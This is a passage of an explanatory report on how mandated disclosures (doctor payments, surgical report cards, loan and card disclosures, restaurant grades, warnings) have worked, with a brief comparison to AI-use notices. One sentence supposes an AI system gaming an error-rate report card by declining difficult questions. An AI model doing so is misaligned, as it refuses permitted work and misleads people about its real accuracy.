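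The effect may also have faded. In 2021 the government extended the Sunshine Act to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, analysed prescriptions by 1.25 million clinicians and found that the extension raised the generic share by 0.23 percentage points, which they judged clinically insignificant. Generics already made up about 85% of these clinicians' prescriptions, so the share had less room to rise. Such a small effect is also hard to isolate, because of the pandemic and because earlier trends differed slightly between the groups compared.

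### What happened when states published surgeons' death rates?

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing "report cards" with death rates after coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries of the heart. Death rates measure something patients want to know, whereas a payment to a doctor is at most a sign that the doctor's advice may be biased. But surgeons could lower their death rates by operating on healthier people as well as by operating better.

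Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, of whom 90 face a 1% risk of dying in surgery and ten face a 15% risk. On average, 2.4% of them will die. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the rate drops to 1% with no gain in skill. If those ten have a 25% risk of dying without the operation, turning them away leads to one additional death on average. Both states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, which weakens the incentive to turn away the sickest but doesn't remove it, because a surgeon can often see risks that aren't in the records.

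*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on elderly Medicare patients to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with states that did not. Hospitals in the two states became less likely to offer bypass surgery to severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not count, according to a University of Bristol summary of the study. Patients and hospitals also became better matched. On balance, though, treatment used more resources and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

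Peterson, DeLong and colleagues had reached a more favourable view of New York in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling on access to care and patient outcomes in the elderly* (1998). They found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among the state's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide, and saw no sign that elderly patients were losing access to surgery.

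Much of the disagreement is about which patients to count. Peterson and colleagues' death rates cover people who had the operation, and those rates can fall because surgeons improved or because they turned away patients whose risks the adjustment missed. Dranove and colleagues also looked at people who might have had the operation, including those refused surgery. Their approach is better suited to judging whether patients as a whole gained, but results from the first few years are weak evidence about later ones, after hospitals had time to act on what they learned.

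Publicity seems to have caused both the improvement in quality and the change in which patients surgeons accept. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a Healthcare Economist blog post comparing Dranove and colleagues' study with later work by Chen and Meinecke, concludes that report cards have these effects only when the public can see them. Yet in their paper on Open Payments, Kanter and colleagues note that patients have been largely unaware of published data on the quality of doctors and hospitals and rarely use them, while doctors and hospitals have responded more.

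### Do consent forms and drug warnings inform people?

Consent forms reach every patient they are meant for, unlike payments websites and report cards, but many people sign them without understanding them. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of people who had agreed to take part in medical research. About three quarters understood that they could withdraw at any time, about 55% could name at least one risk, and only about half understood that their treatment would be chosen at random. Trial forms are often more complicated than those for routine care, so these figures may not apply to ordinary surgery. A form can also serve its legal purpose of recording permission even when the patient has understood little of it.

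Drug warnings mainly reach doctors, and some have changed treatment a great deal. In 2003 and 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. In the trials behind the warning, about 4% of young patients taking the drugs had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No patients in the trials died by suicide. The FDA asked doctors to weigh the risk against the patient's need and to watch patients closely, but did not tell them to stop prescribing.

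Antidepressant prescribing fell after the FDA warnings, for older adults as well as young people. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 11 health plans covering about 7.5 million people. Two years after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the previous trend among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. It was also about 15% lower among adults aged 30 to 64, whom the warnings did not concern. Some of those patients probably lost a treatment that would have helped them.

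Researchers dispute whether the decline in antidepressant use led to more suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults, while suicides did not change. Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) replied in *Study findings on FDA antidepressant warnings and suicide attempts in young people* that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts and that other national data showed no increase. Lu and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the warnings from that of the alarming news coverage that came with them. The decline's spread to older adults doesn't depend on this dispute. It resembles the fall in trust after Open Payments, when doctors who had taken no payments probably lost some of their patients' confidence too.

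### How do AI-use notices compare?

These mandates differ in whether they report a measured outcome, what choice they give the recipient, and whose reputation they affect.

| What is disclosed | Measured outcome | Recipient's choice | Reputation at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to doctors | None, only a possible source of bias | Question a prescription or change doctor | A named doctor's |
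| Surgical death rates | Deaths, adjusted imperfectly for illness | Another surgeon, if there is time | A named surgeon's or hospital's |
| Risks on a consent form | Sometimes the rate of complications | Accept or refuse treatment | Usually nobody's |
| Drug warnings | Harm estimated from trials or reports | Prescribe, monitor or choose another treatment | The drug's and its maker's |
| AI use | None in most notices | Check, ignore or look elsewhere | The discloser's, if people think less of AI-assisted work |

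An AI-use notice most resembles a payment disclosure, since both report only a circumstance that may affect quality. A report card for an AI system would instead give its error rate on a particular kind of question. That would be more useful, but a company might improve its score by having the system decline difficult questions, just as a surgeon might by turning away high-risk patients.

The choices people have after a disclosure vary more from rule to rule. California's disclaimer on clinical messages gives patients a way to reach a human without giving up the appointment. Rose and colleagues' letters offered less, as far as their results show. A banner on a customer-service chatbot may give the user no option except to leave. A reader of a labelled news article can look for another account, but that takes time, as looking for another specialist does for a patient.

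The medical evidence suggests that disclosure changes what disclosers do mainly when their reputation is at stake. A notice on a companion chatbot embarrasses nobody, since its users and operator already take the AI for granted. A doctor who must tell patients that AI drafted a letter, or a researcher who must tell a journal about using AI, has more to lose and is more like a doctor listed on Open Payments. They might use AI less, review its work more carefully or hide their use of it. Using it less would help only where AI had been making the work worse. A clinic that dropped an accurate drafting tool to avoid the disclaimer would make the same mistake as a doctor who stopped prescribing statins to patients who needed them.

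## What have disclosure mandates in finance and consumer markets done?

Researchers can seldom tell whether a patient chose well after a medical disclosure. Loan choices are easier to judge because, when two loans have otherwise the same terms, the cheaper one is the right choice. Researchers can count how many borrowers a disclosure helped and how many it misled. In restaurants and shops, inspection and sales records show what businesses changed and what customers bought.

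### Did borrowers choose better loans?

American mortgage brokers arrange loans between borrowers and lenders. A lender will pay a broker extra for a loan with an interest rate above its standard one. In the early 2000s, this payment was about $2,500 on a $100,000 loan with a rate three quarters of a percentage point higher. The broker can use the money to reduce the borrower's upfront charges, or keep it. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development suspected that many brokers kept it, and in 2002 proposed that brokers disclose the payment so that borrowers could bargain or look elsewhere.

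Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the proposal for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. They showed loan forms to 517 people in shopping malls who had recently taken out a mortgage or were looking for one. Some people, chosen at random, saw one of three versions of the disclosure, and the rest saw the same forms without it. In one pair of loans, the interest rates and monthly payments were identical, but the broker's loan cost $300 less upfront. Lacko and Pappalardo's full report gives the figures:

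| Line on the form | Broker's loan | Direct lender's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Origination charge before the lender's payment | $4,300 | $1,500 |
| Payment from the lender | −$3,100 | $0 |
| Origination charge the borrower pays | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Other settlement charges | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total settlement charges | $2,200 | $2,500 |

About 90% of people without the disclosure, who saw only the last three lines, identified the cheaper loan. Among those who saw all five lines, 63% to 72% did, depending on the version. Between 16% and 27% of people who saw the disclosure said they would choose the more expensive loan, compared with at most 3% of those who didn't see it.

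Many people evidently treated the broker's pay as an extra cost to themselves, although the form still gave the correct total. The proposal also applied only to brokers, so direct lenders would not have had to disclose their earnings from a high interest rate, which can be just as large. When the researchers showed people two loans that cost the same, at least 95% of those without the disclosure recognised this. Only about half of those with it did, and most of those who got it wrong thought the direct lender's loan was cheaper.

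Lacko and Pappalardo simplified the forms, so their results apply to borrowers who notice and read the disclosure. Fewer people would do so in a real stack of mortgage papers. The experiment also never made the broker's loan the more expensive one. If it had, the same prejudice against brokers would have led people to the right answer. But nine in ten people had already found the cheaper loan without the disclosure, so it could have helped few of those who could see the total cost.

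The FTC economists recommended clearer disclosure of the cost itself. Lacko and Pappalardo later interviewed 36 recent borrowers and tested current and redesigned forms on more than 800 people (*Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, 2007). The FTC concluded that better disclosures can significantly help borrowers recognise what a loan costs.

Even a disclosure about costs may change little. The CARD Act, a US credit card law of 2009, requires monthly statements to show how long it would take to clear the balance with minimum payments, and the total cost of doing so. Statements also show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months, which was about 3.7% of the balance at the average interest rate of the time. Paying a typical minimum of 2% would have taken nearly seven years.

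The same law also limited fees. Banks could no longer charge customers for exceeding their credit limit unless the customers had agreed to the fee in advance, and the usual late fee fell from about $40 to $25, or $35 for people who had already paid late recently. Researchers could therefore compare a disclosure with a direct restriction in the same market. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) used records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover and whose fees and balances had previously followed the same trends.

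| Part of the CARD Act | Change relative to small-business cards | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on fees | Fees fell by 1.6% of the average balance, and by 5.3% for people with low credit scores | $11.9 billion |
| Repayment disclosure | The share of customers paying about the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3% | At most $57 million |

The fee limits saved customers over 200 times as much as the disclosure did, even using the highest estimate of the disclosure's effect. Banks did not appear to recover the lost fees by raising interest rates, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that they recovered some of them.

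Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether the customers who moved to the 36-month amount had previously paid less or more. If some had paid more, the disclosure cost them money by making slower repayment look recommended. Many customers may not have seen the disclosure, because those who banked online often had to open a PDF of their statement to find it. The result is therefore better evidence of how this disclosure worked as banks delivered it than of how a more visible one might work.

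The evidence from payday loans is more encouraging. A payday lender typically advances a few hundred dollars until the borrower's next payday for a fee of about $15 per $100. Borrowers who can't repay often renew the loan and pay the fee again. The law already required lenders to disclose an annual percentage rate (APR), which was usually above 400%. In a telephone survey of 185 borrowers, about half said they didn't know the APR on a typical payday loan. Most of those who estimated the cost of borrowing $300 for three months gave the fee for a single pay period.

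In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) worked with a national payday lending chain to test other ways of presenting the cost of a loan. For two weeks in 2008, staff at 77 shops gave borrowers their cash in one of four envelopes, with the version varying at random from day to day. One compared, in dollars, the fees for borrowing $300 from a payday lender with the interest on a credit card. For three months, the payday loan cost $270 and the card $15. Another compared annual rates, a third showed how many times people usually renew a loan before repaying it, and the fourth was the company's ordinary envelope, used as a control.

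Over the next four months, borrowers in the control group took out a loan in 54% of pay periods. The rate was 5.9 percentage points (11%) lower among those who received the dollar comparison, and the average amount they borrowed per pay period was $55 (23%) lower. The effect was larger in the second pay period than in the first, perhaps because people needed time to find the money to pay off their existing loan.

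Only the envelope with the dollar comparison significantly reduced the likelihood of borrowing in every version of the analysis, but the researchers could not rule out that all three envelopes worked equally well. Of the 6,538 borrowers staff asked to take part, only 1,441 agreed, and they may have been more open to persuasion than the rest. According to *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a Credit Slips blog post about the experiment, only people who borrowed a small share of their income changed their behaviour. Those with larger loans may have been unable to stop renewing them.

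Bertrand and Morse measured how much people borrowed, not whether they were right to borrow. A worker who takes a payday loan to repair the car she drives to work may be making a sensible decision at a high price, and the data don't distinguish her from someone who failed to add up the fees. However, a dollar comparison is more likely than a general warning about payday lenders to help people tell such cases apart, because it gives the cost the borrower has to weigh against the repair.

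### Did restaurant grades make food safer?

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window. Inspections had taken place for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records with the tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before letter grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%.

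Higher scores might have meant cleaner kitchens, or more lenient inspectors who knew how much a B would now cost the owner. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness. They estimated that the grades had reduced such admissions by 20% relative to the rest of California, which suggested that kitchens had become cleaner. A related study by Simon, Leslie and colleagues reported a 13.1% fall in admissions in 1998.

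This became one of the most influential findings in research on disclosure. The 2014 review by Loewenstein and colleagues called it a paradigm of success. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

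Ho and colleagues had accepted the finding too, but began to doubt it while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fluctuated so much that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect in a trial. The researchers then extended the Californian hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed cases, which are far more numerous than admissions.

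The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. The main cause was contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large ranch. Cases were already falling by 1995, when Jin and Leslie's data begin, and they fell throughout the region. In 1998, the first year of the grades, reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

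Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern Californian counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the method produced an estimated effect of similar size. When they corrected what they considered an error in the statistical model and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of the grades fell to about zero.

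In a reply of the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion. They confirmed that illness in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. This could mean that the Los Angeles grades also made restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaner. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question this explanation, which would require one county's rule to have immediately affected a region of ten counties. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, because it accounts for why illness fell in all of these counties and why the fall began several years before the grades.

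Ho and colleagues disputed only the effect on health and did not re-examine the inspection scores or restaurant revenues, so the evidence that customers paid attention to the grades still stands. But the fall in illness was the main reason to believe that higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Without it, lenient inspectors could explain some or all of the rise in scores.

Grades from other cities give reason to take that possibility seriously. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. Almost every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a restaurant's score in one year had little relation to its later scores, so a customer who chose an A over a B was relying on a poor guide to how clean the kitchen would be that evening. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018)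 is more favourable. It reports that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before, and links the programme to fewer salmonella cases. The increase in A grades has the same two possible explanations as in Los Angeles.

How a grade is displayed also affects how much customers respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on the site reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. An alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%, although it used the same threshold for a low score. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second one.

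### What did calorie labels and posted prices change?

Loewenstein and colleagues found that calorie labels generally do little to change what diners order. Starbucks in New York is a partial exception. After the city required chains to post calories, average calories per purchase at Starbucks fell by 6%, according to a study cited in *TMI?* (Bubb 2015), a review of the debate over mandatory disclosure. People bought lighter food but did not change their drinks. In surveys, customers' knowledge of the products' calorie content did not improve significantly, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when explaining their choices.

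The labels may thus have worked mainly by reminding people to think about calories. Chicago Booth's *Consumer Protection Takes More Than Transparency* describes experiments by Oleg Urminsky and Indranil Goswami that tested this idea with more than 2,000 people. When participants chose a chicken sandwich without calorie information, their choices averaged 529 calories. The average was 484 when the count appeared in large, bold type, and 498 when participants saw no count but were asked to estimate the calories. Asking for an estimate produced about two thirds of the reduction without providing any information. Small labels like those common on packaging were less effective than prominent ones.

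Such a reminder resembles a shift in response bias, because it makes people more wary of calories in general without helping them tell which of two sandwiches has fewer. That may be enough for someone who wants to eat less, but it would be less useful to someone who already eats too little or who wrongly believes the salad is the lighter meal. Urminsky and Goswami found that when people's beliefs about a food conflicted with its label, some followed their beliefs.

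A diner who ordered the same dishes as before would have gained little from the healthier main courses that restaurants added after the labelling laws. The effect of labelling is clearer for food sold in shops. Before a 1990 law required nutrition labels, American producers usually labelled their low-fat salad dressings but not the others, whose fat content varied considerably. The economist Alan Mathios found, in a study Bubb describes, that sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once all dressings had labels. Before the law, shoppers could have guessed that an unlabelled dressing was fatty, but they could not have known which ones had the most fat.

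Posted prices can also help people who never look at them. In 2007 Italy required petrol stations near its motorways to post their prices on electronic roadside signs. Pradeep Chintagunta and Federico Rossi estimated that fewer than 10% of drivers used the signs to find the cheapest station, but prices still fell by one euro cent per litre, or about 20% of the stations' margin, according to Chicago Booth. The effect was strongest at stations near the signs. A station that lowers its price to attract the few drivers who compare has to charge everyone else that price too.

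After 27 American states published hospital prices online, Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and Mark Maffett found that list prices for the published procedures fell by 6.4%, mostly at the hospitals that had charged the most. But hospitals also reduced the discounts that insurers negotiate from the list price, so the prices that patients and insurers actually paid did not fall. List prices alone would therefore have made the disclosure look effective. Hospitals wanted to avoid a reputation for overcharging, but patients had little reason to compare prices because insurance covered most of the bill.

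### Warnings that nobody reads

A disclosure that is accurate and useful on its own may be lost among others. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider counted 49 disclosure documents at a typical American mortgage closing, the meeting at which the buyer signs for the loan. Bubb repeats their example of Richard Posner, a prominent judge, who admitted signing the papers for a home loan without reading them. Each document that a legislature adds reduces the attention borrowers can give to the rest, though it may look harmless because it costs little to print.

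Short warnings can also go unread. Since the 1980s, American cigarette packets have carried brief text warnings about lung cancer, heart disease and other illnesses, but Bubb says these had little effect because many smokers ignored them. In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration issued a rule to replace them with graphic pictures, such as images of diseased lungs, but a court struck it down the following year. Bubb cites a study estimating that similar labels in Canada reduced the share of people who smoke by 12% to 20%.

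Pictures can change behaviour without making people better informed. About half of smokers die of a smoking-related illness. In survey data that Bubb examined, 41.5% of smokers underestimated this risk, while the rest were about right or overestimated it. A frightening picture tends to raise everyone's estimate, so it would make the underestimators more accurate and the majority less accurate. An accurate statistic would in theory correct mistakes in both directions, but only for smokers who read it.

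Bubb thinks the pictures may still be justified, because smoking is addictive, kills very large numbers of people and usually begins before adulthood. But this argument supports discouraging smoking whatever smokers believe about the risk, and it applies only where almost everyone would be better off making the same choice. It doesn't apply to a traveller deciding whether to trust a weather forecast, because some forecasts are right and others are wrong.

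### Does mandated disclosure generally fail?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), which Bubb reviews, Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that mandated disclosure is a failure that nobody can fix, and that there should be a presumption against it. They compare it with bloodletting, which doctors were right to abandon even before they had anything better. Their main examples are consumer credit, consent to medical treatment and privacy policies.

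Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people often avoid decisions or make them quickly, whereas disclosure laws are usually based on the assumption that people want to make important decisions carefully for themselves. In one study they cite, half of patients wanted the doctor to choose their treatment. In another, employees typically spent less than an hour choosing the investments for their retirement plan. Many people also lack the reading or numerical skills needed to understand a disclosure. It is also sensible to skip most disclosures, since nobody could read all the ones they receive in a day.

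They do not think shorter disclosures would solve the problem, because complicated decisions remain complicated however short the form. The annual percentage rate reduces the cost of a loan to one number, but a borrower who knows it must still decide whether to prefer a lower rate or a lower monthly payment, and how much to pay to avoid a penalty for early repayment. They also expect any simple disclosure to get longer, because legislators respond to each new problem by adding to the disclosure.

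Bubb accepts much of this. He agrees that long disclosures usually go unread, and expects that careful cost-benefit analysis would lead governments to repeal many of them. But he opposes a presumption either for or against disclosure. When a programme has worked in one place and failed in another, he would ask what the first did differently. He counts the salad dressings as a success and the Los Angeles restaurant grades as a probable one, and argues that poor inspection systems explain the disappointing results in New York and San Diego.

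Ho and colleagues' findings, published four years later, considerably weaken the restaurant example. They also weaken the more optimistic case in *Full Disclosure* (2007), in which Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil used the Los Angeles grades as their model of a successful policy. Fung and his coauthors rated six of the eight disclosure policies they examined in detail as at least moderately effective. Bubb had already doubted that as many as three quarters of such policies work.

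Even so, the evidence supports Bubb's position better than a general presumption of failure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider ask whether a disclosure brings people close to the understanding they need to make a good decision. Few disclosures could pass that test, but some are worth having anyway. Most borrowers who received the payday envelope still borrowed, and Bertrand and Morse do not say that better disclosure would be enough to solve the problem, but they do point out that the envelope reduced borrowing by 11% at relatively low cost. The Italian fuel signs lowered prices even though more than 90% of drivers did not use them.

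Bubb adds that disclosure is often an alternative to stronger measures. When a government knows what most people should choose, requiring or forbidding something usually works better and has more predictable effects. The CARD Act fits this argument, since hardly anyone wants to pay a surprise fee and its fee limits saved cardholders far more than its repayment disclosures did. Disclosure is more useful when people's needs differ, as they do with payday loans, or when a ban would be impractical.

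### What do the successes have in common?

The disclosures that worked best gave people a simple grade, price or quantity for comparing their options at or near the moment of choice, and someone other than the seller could check the information. Unsuccessful disclosures usually lacked at least one of these features, though which one varied.

| Disclosure | What people could compare | When they saw it | Who could check it | What followed |
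|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday fees in dollars | Three months' fees with a credit card's | With the cash, before the next loan | Borrowers, from the posted fees | Less borrowing |
| Restaurant grades in Los Angeles | Letter grades | At the door | County inspectors | Revenue followed the grades, but better health is unproven |
| Fat content of salad dressings | Fat in each bottle | At the shelf | A laboratory | Lower sales of the fattiest dressings |
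| Italian fuel signs | Prices at nearby stations | On the road | Drivers, at the pump | Slightly lower prices |
| Credit card repayment costs | Two ways of repaying | On a statement that many did not open | Anyone with the balance and interest rate | Almost no change |
| Hospital list prices | Prices that few patients pay | On a website, if they looked | Insurers and patients, from their bills | Lower list prices, but no lower payments |
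| Mortgage brokers' pay | One seller's pay with nothing for the other | While comparing loans | The lender who paid it | More wrong choices |

For disclosure to help buyers, it has to let them compare something they care about across all the options. Fat content met both conditions once every bottle carried a label. Brokers' pay met neither, because it was not the borrower's cost and direct lenders did not have to disclose their own pay. Borrowers saw the figure just as they were choosing a loan, which probably made the harm worse.

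The payday envelopes and the credit card statements both restated the cost of a debt in dollars, and timing may explain part of the difference in their effects. Every borrower in the payday experiment left the shop holding the envelope, whereas many cardholders never opened the statement. But the two groups also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested the same message in both settings. The San Francisco experiment is a closer comparison, because Yelp's alert made an existing score more prominent and customers responded further.

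We can learn less from these cases about outside checking, because somebody could check nearly all of the disclosures, including the unsuccessful ones. The restaurant grades do show what happens when the checking is poor. Customers in San Diego saw a simple letter grade from an official inspector at the door, but almost every restaurant had an A, so they could not use the grades to choose between restaurants.

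## Can disclosing a risk make people less careful?

Most disclosures that failed in banks and shops failed because people ignored or misread them. Disclosure can also change the discloser's behavior, sometimes for the worse. An adviser who has warned a client about a bias may feel less obliged to resist it. Psychologists call this moral licensing, which means feeling freer to act badly or carelessly after doing something good. If this also happens with AI, an analyst who discloses that AI drafted a report might feel less need to check it.

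### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which tested whether disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest protects the person who takes the advice. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full.

The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knowing it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Each estimator received one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and then estimated its value.

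Estimators earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value. The payment fell by 50 cents for every further 50 cents of error, so an estimate more than $5 out earned nothing. Some advisers earned money on the same scale, and their estimators saw a note explaining this. The other advisers had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. Some of their estimators saw a note in large bold type disclosing this, and the rest saw no disclosure. All the advisers also recorded a private guess, with a bonus for accuracy, which showed how much they exaggerated.

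| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus private guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

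Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators became warier and set their own estimates about $2.50 further from the suggestions, but the suggestions had risen by $4. The estimators' errors therefore grew by 30%, and they earned about a fifth less, while the advisers earned more. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the changes in earnings narrowly missed significance.

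People tend to underestimate what a jar of coins is worth, which complicates the result because inflated advice could bring an estimator closer to the truth. The average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, even though individual estimates were further off. Cain and his colleagues therefore also measured errors against what advisers without a conflict thought the jars were worth. By that standard, disclosure still raised the average error, from $4.52 to $6.20.

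A later experiment avoided the problem by using houses near the university that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each of the 261 participants kept the same partner for four rounds, and the advisers had information about comparable sales that the estimators lacked. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when they kept it hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Among advisers without a conflict, disclosing their incentives changed the average suggestion by only about $300. Disclosing therefore inflated advice only when the adviser had something to gain. Estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed a conflict.

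Estimators may have discounted too little because a number is hard to disregard once seen. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students saw a figure that was 50% too high or too low before answering questions such as how many people live in the United States. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The warnings made no significant difference.

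### Exaggeration or licence?

Advisers might have exaggerated more because they expected clients to discount their advice and wanted to compensate. The researchers call this strategic exaggeration. Moral licensing would also lead advisers to exaggerate more, because misleading a client seems fairer to an adviser once the client has been warned.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested strategic exaggeration and licensing separately. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, which is consistent with strategic exaggeration. A smaller group made it less biased because they expected an informed client to dismiss advice that was too obviously inflated. The evidence for licensing was more consistent. Participants judged it less unethical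 to mislead someone deliberately if a disclosure had come first.

That result concerns what people find acceptable, which is weaker evidence than how they act. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of research on moral licensing in general, concludes that the effect varies with whether other people are watching.

The 2011 paper also found a partial remedy. People gave biased advice less weight when they received unbiased advice alongside it. But this seemed to work only if they saw both at once, knew which adviser had the conflict of interest, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Readers of an AI-assisted report rarely have a second report to compare it with.

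### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also make it socially awkward to reject advice. For *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice lotteries while the adviser watched. Both partners saw the full list of prizes. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test preferred it.

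Some advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked lottery B. Most of them recommended B, whether or not they had to disclose this interest. When they didn't disclose it, 53% of the choosers who were advised to pick B did so. When they disclosed it, 81% did, so disclosure increased overreliance even though it reduced trust in the advice.

Choosers who knew about the adviser's conflict of interest felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Refusing could look like withholding a favour or accusing the adviser of corruption. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when choosers decided in private, or when they could change their minds later. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) found that people worried about signalling distrust even when the law required the disclosure and the conflict was small.

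### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

In all these experiments, advisers had to accept the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) showed that the results can reverse when advisers have a choice. Each adviser advised a stranger on how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled. The adviser knew the exact number, but the stranger could see only nine of the dots. The stranger earned $5 for an estimate within ten of the right number. The adviser earned the most, $10, if the estimate was at least 100 too high.

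Advisers had to work under these terms in the first experiment, but in the second they could choose to earn $5 for an accurate estimate instead.

| | Conflict unavoidable, not disclosed | Conflict unavoidable, disclosed | Conflict avoidable, no disclosure | Conflict avoidable, disclosure required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice, in dots above the truth | 29 | 92 | 62 | 8 |
| Advisees within ten dots | 27% | 13% | 14% | 35% |
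| Average advisee earnings | $1.37 | $0.65 | $0.71 | $1.73 |

When advisers could refuse the conflict of interest, 63% accepted it if nobody would know, but only 33% did if they had to disclose it. Those who refused earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted, and most gave an ethical reason for refusing. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was mandatory, and about 24% when it was voluntary. Voluntary disclosure may have worked so well because advisees learned whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose, which people seldom notice in ordinary life.

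Advisers who accepted the conflict and disclosed it did not give significantly more biased advice than those who accepted it without disclosing it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that licensing works mainly when people can tell themselves they had no choice. But only 17 advisers in the second experiment accepted a conflict they had to disclose, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The main finding fits field evidence from medicine, where some doctors gave up small payments once the public could see them.

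### Why the laboratory findings disagree

Advisers who want repeat business have another reason to be honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied this with 72 people playing experts and investors. Investors used star ratings to choose between two experts, then relied on the chosen expert's valuations to pick one of two coin jars. An expert earned 75 cents for each investor who chose them and 50 cents more if that investor picked jar A.

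Without disclosure, the experts did not favour jar A, so the ratings seem to have prevented bias. When investors knew about the bonus, the bias returned, and experts valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. Investors also became more likely to pick jar A, other things being equal. The bias was small, at about 3% of an average jar's value. Most of an expert's income came from being chosen, and Deck and Tracy caution that a larger conflict might produce different results.

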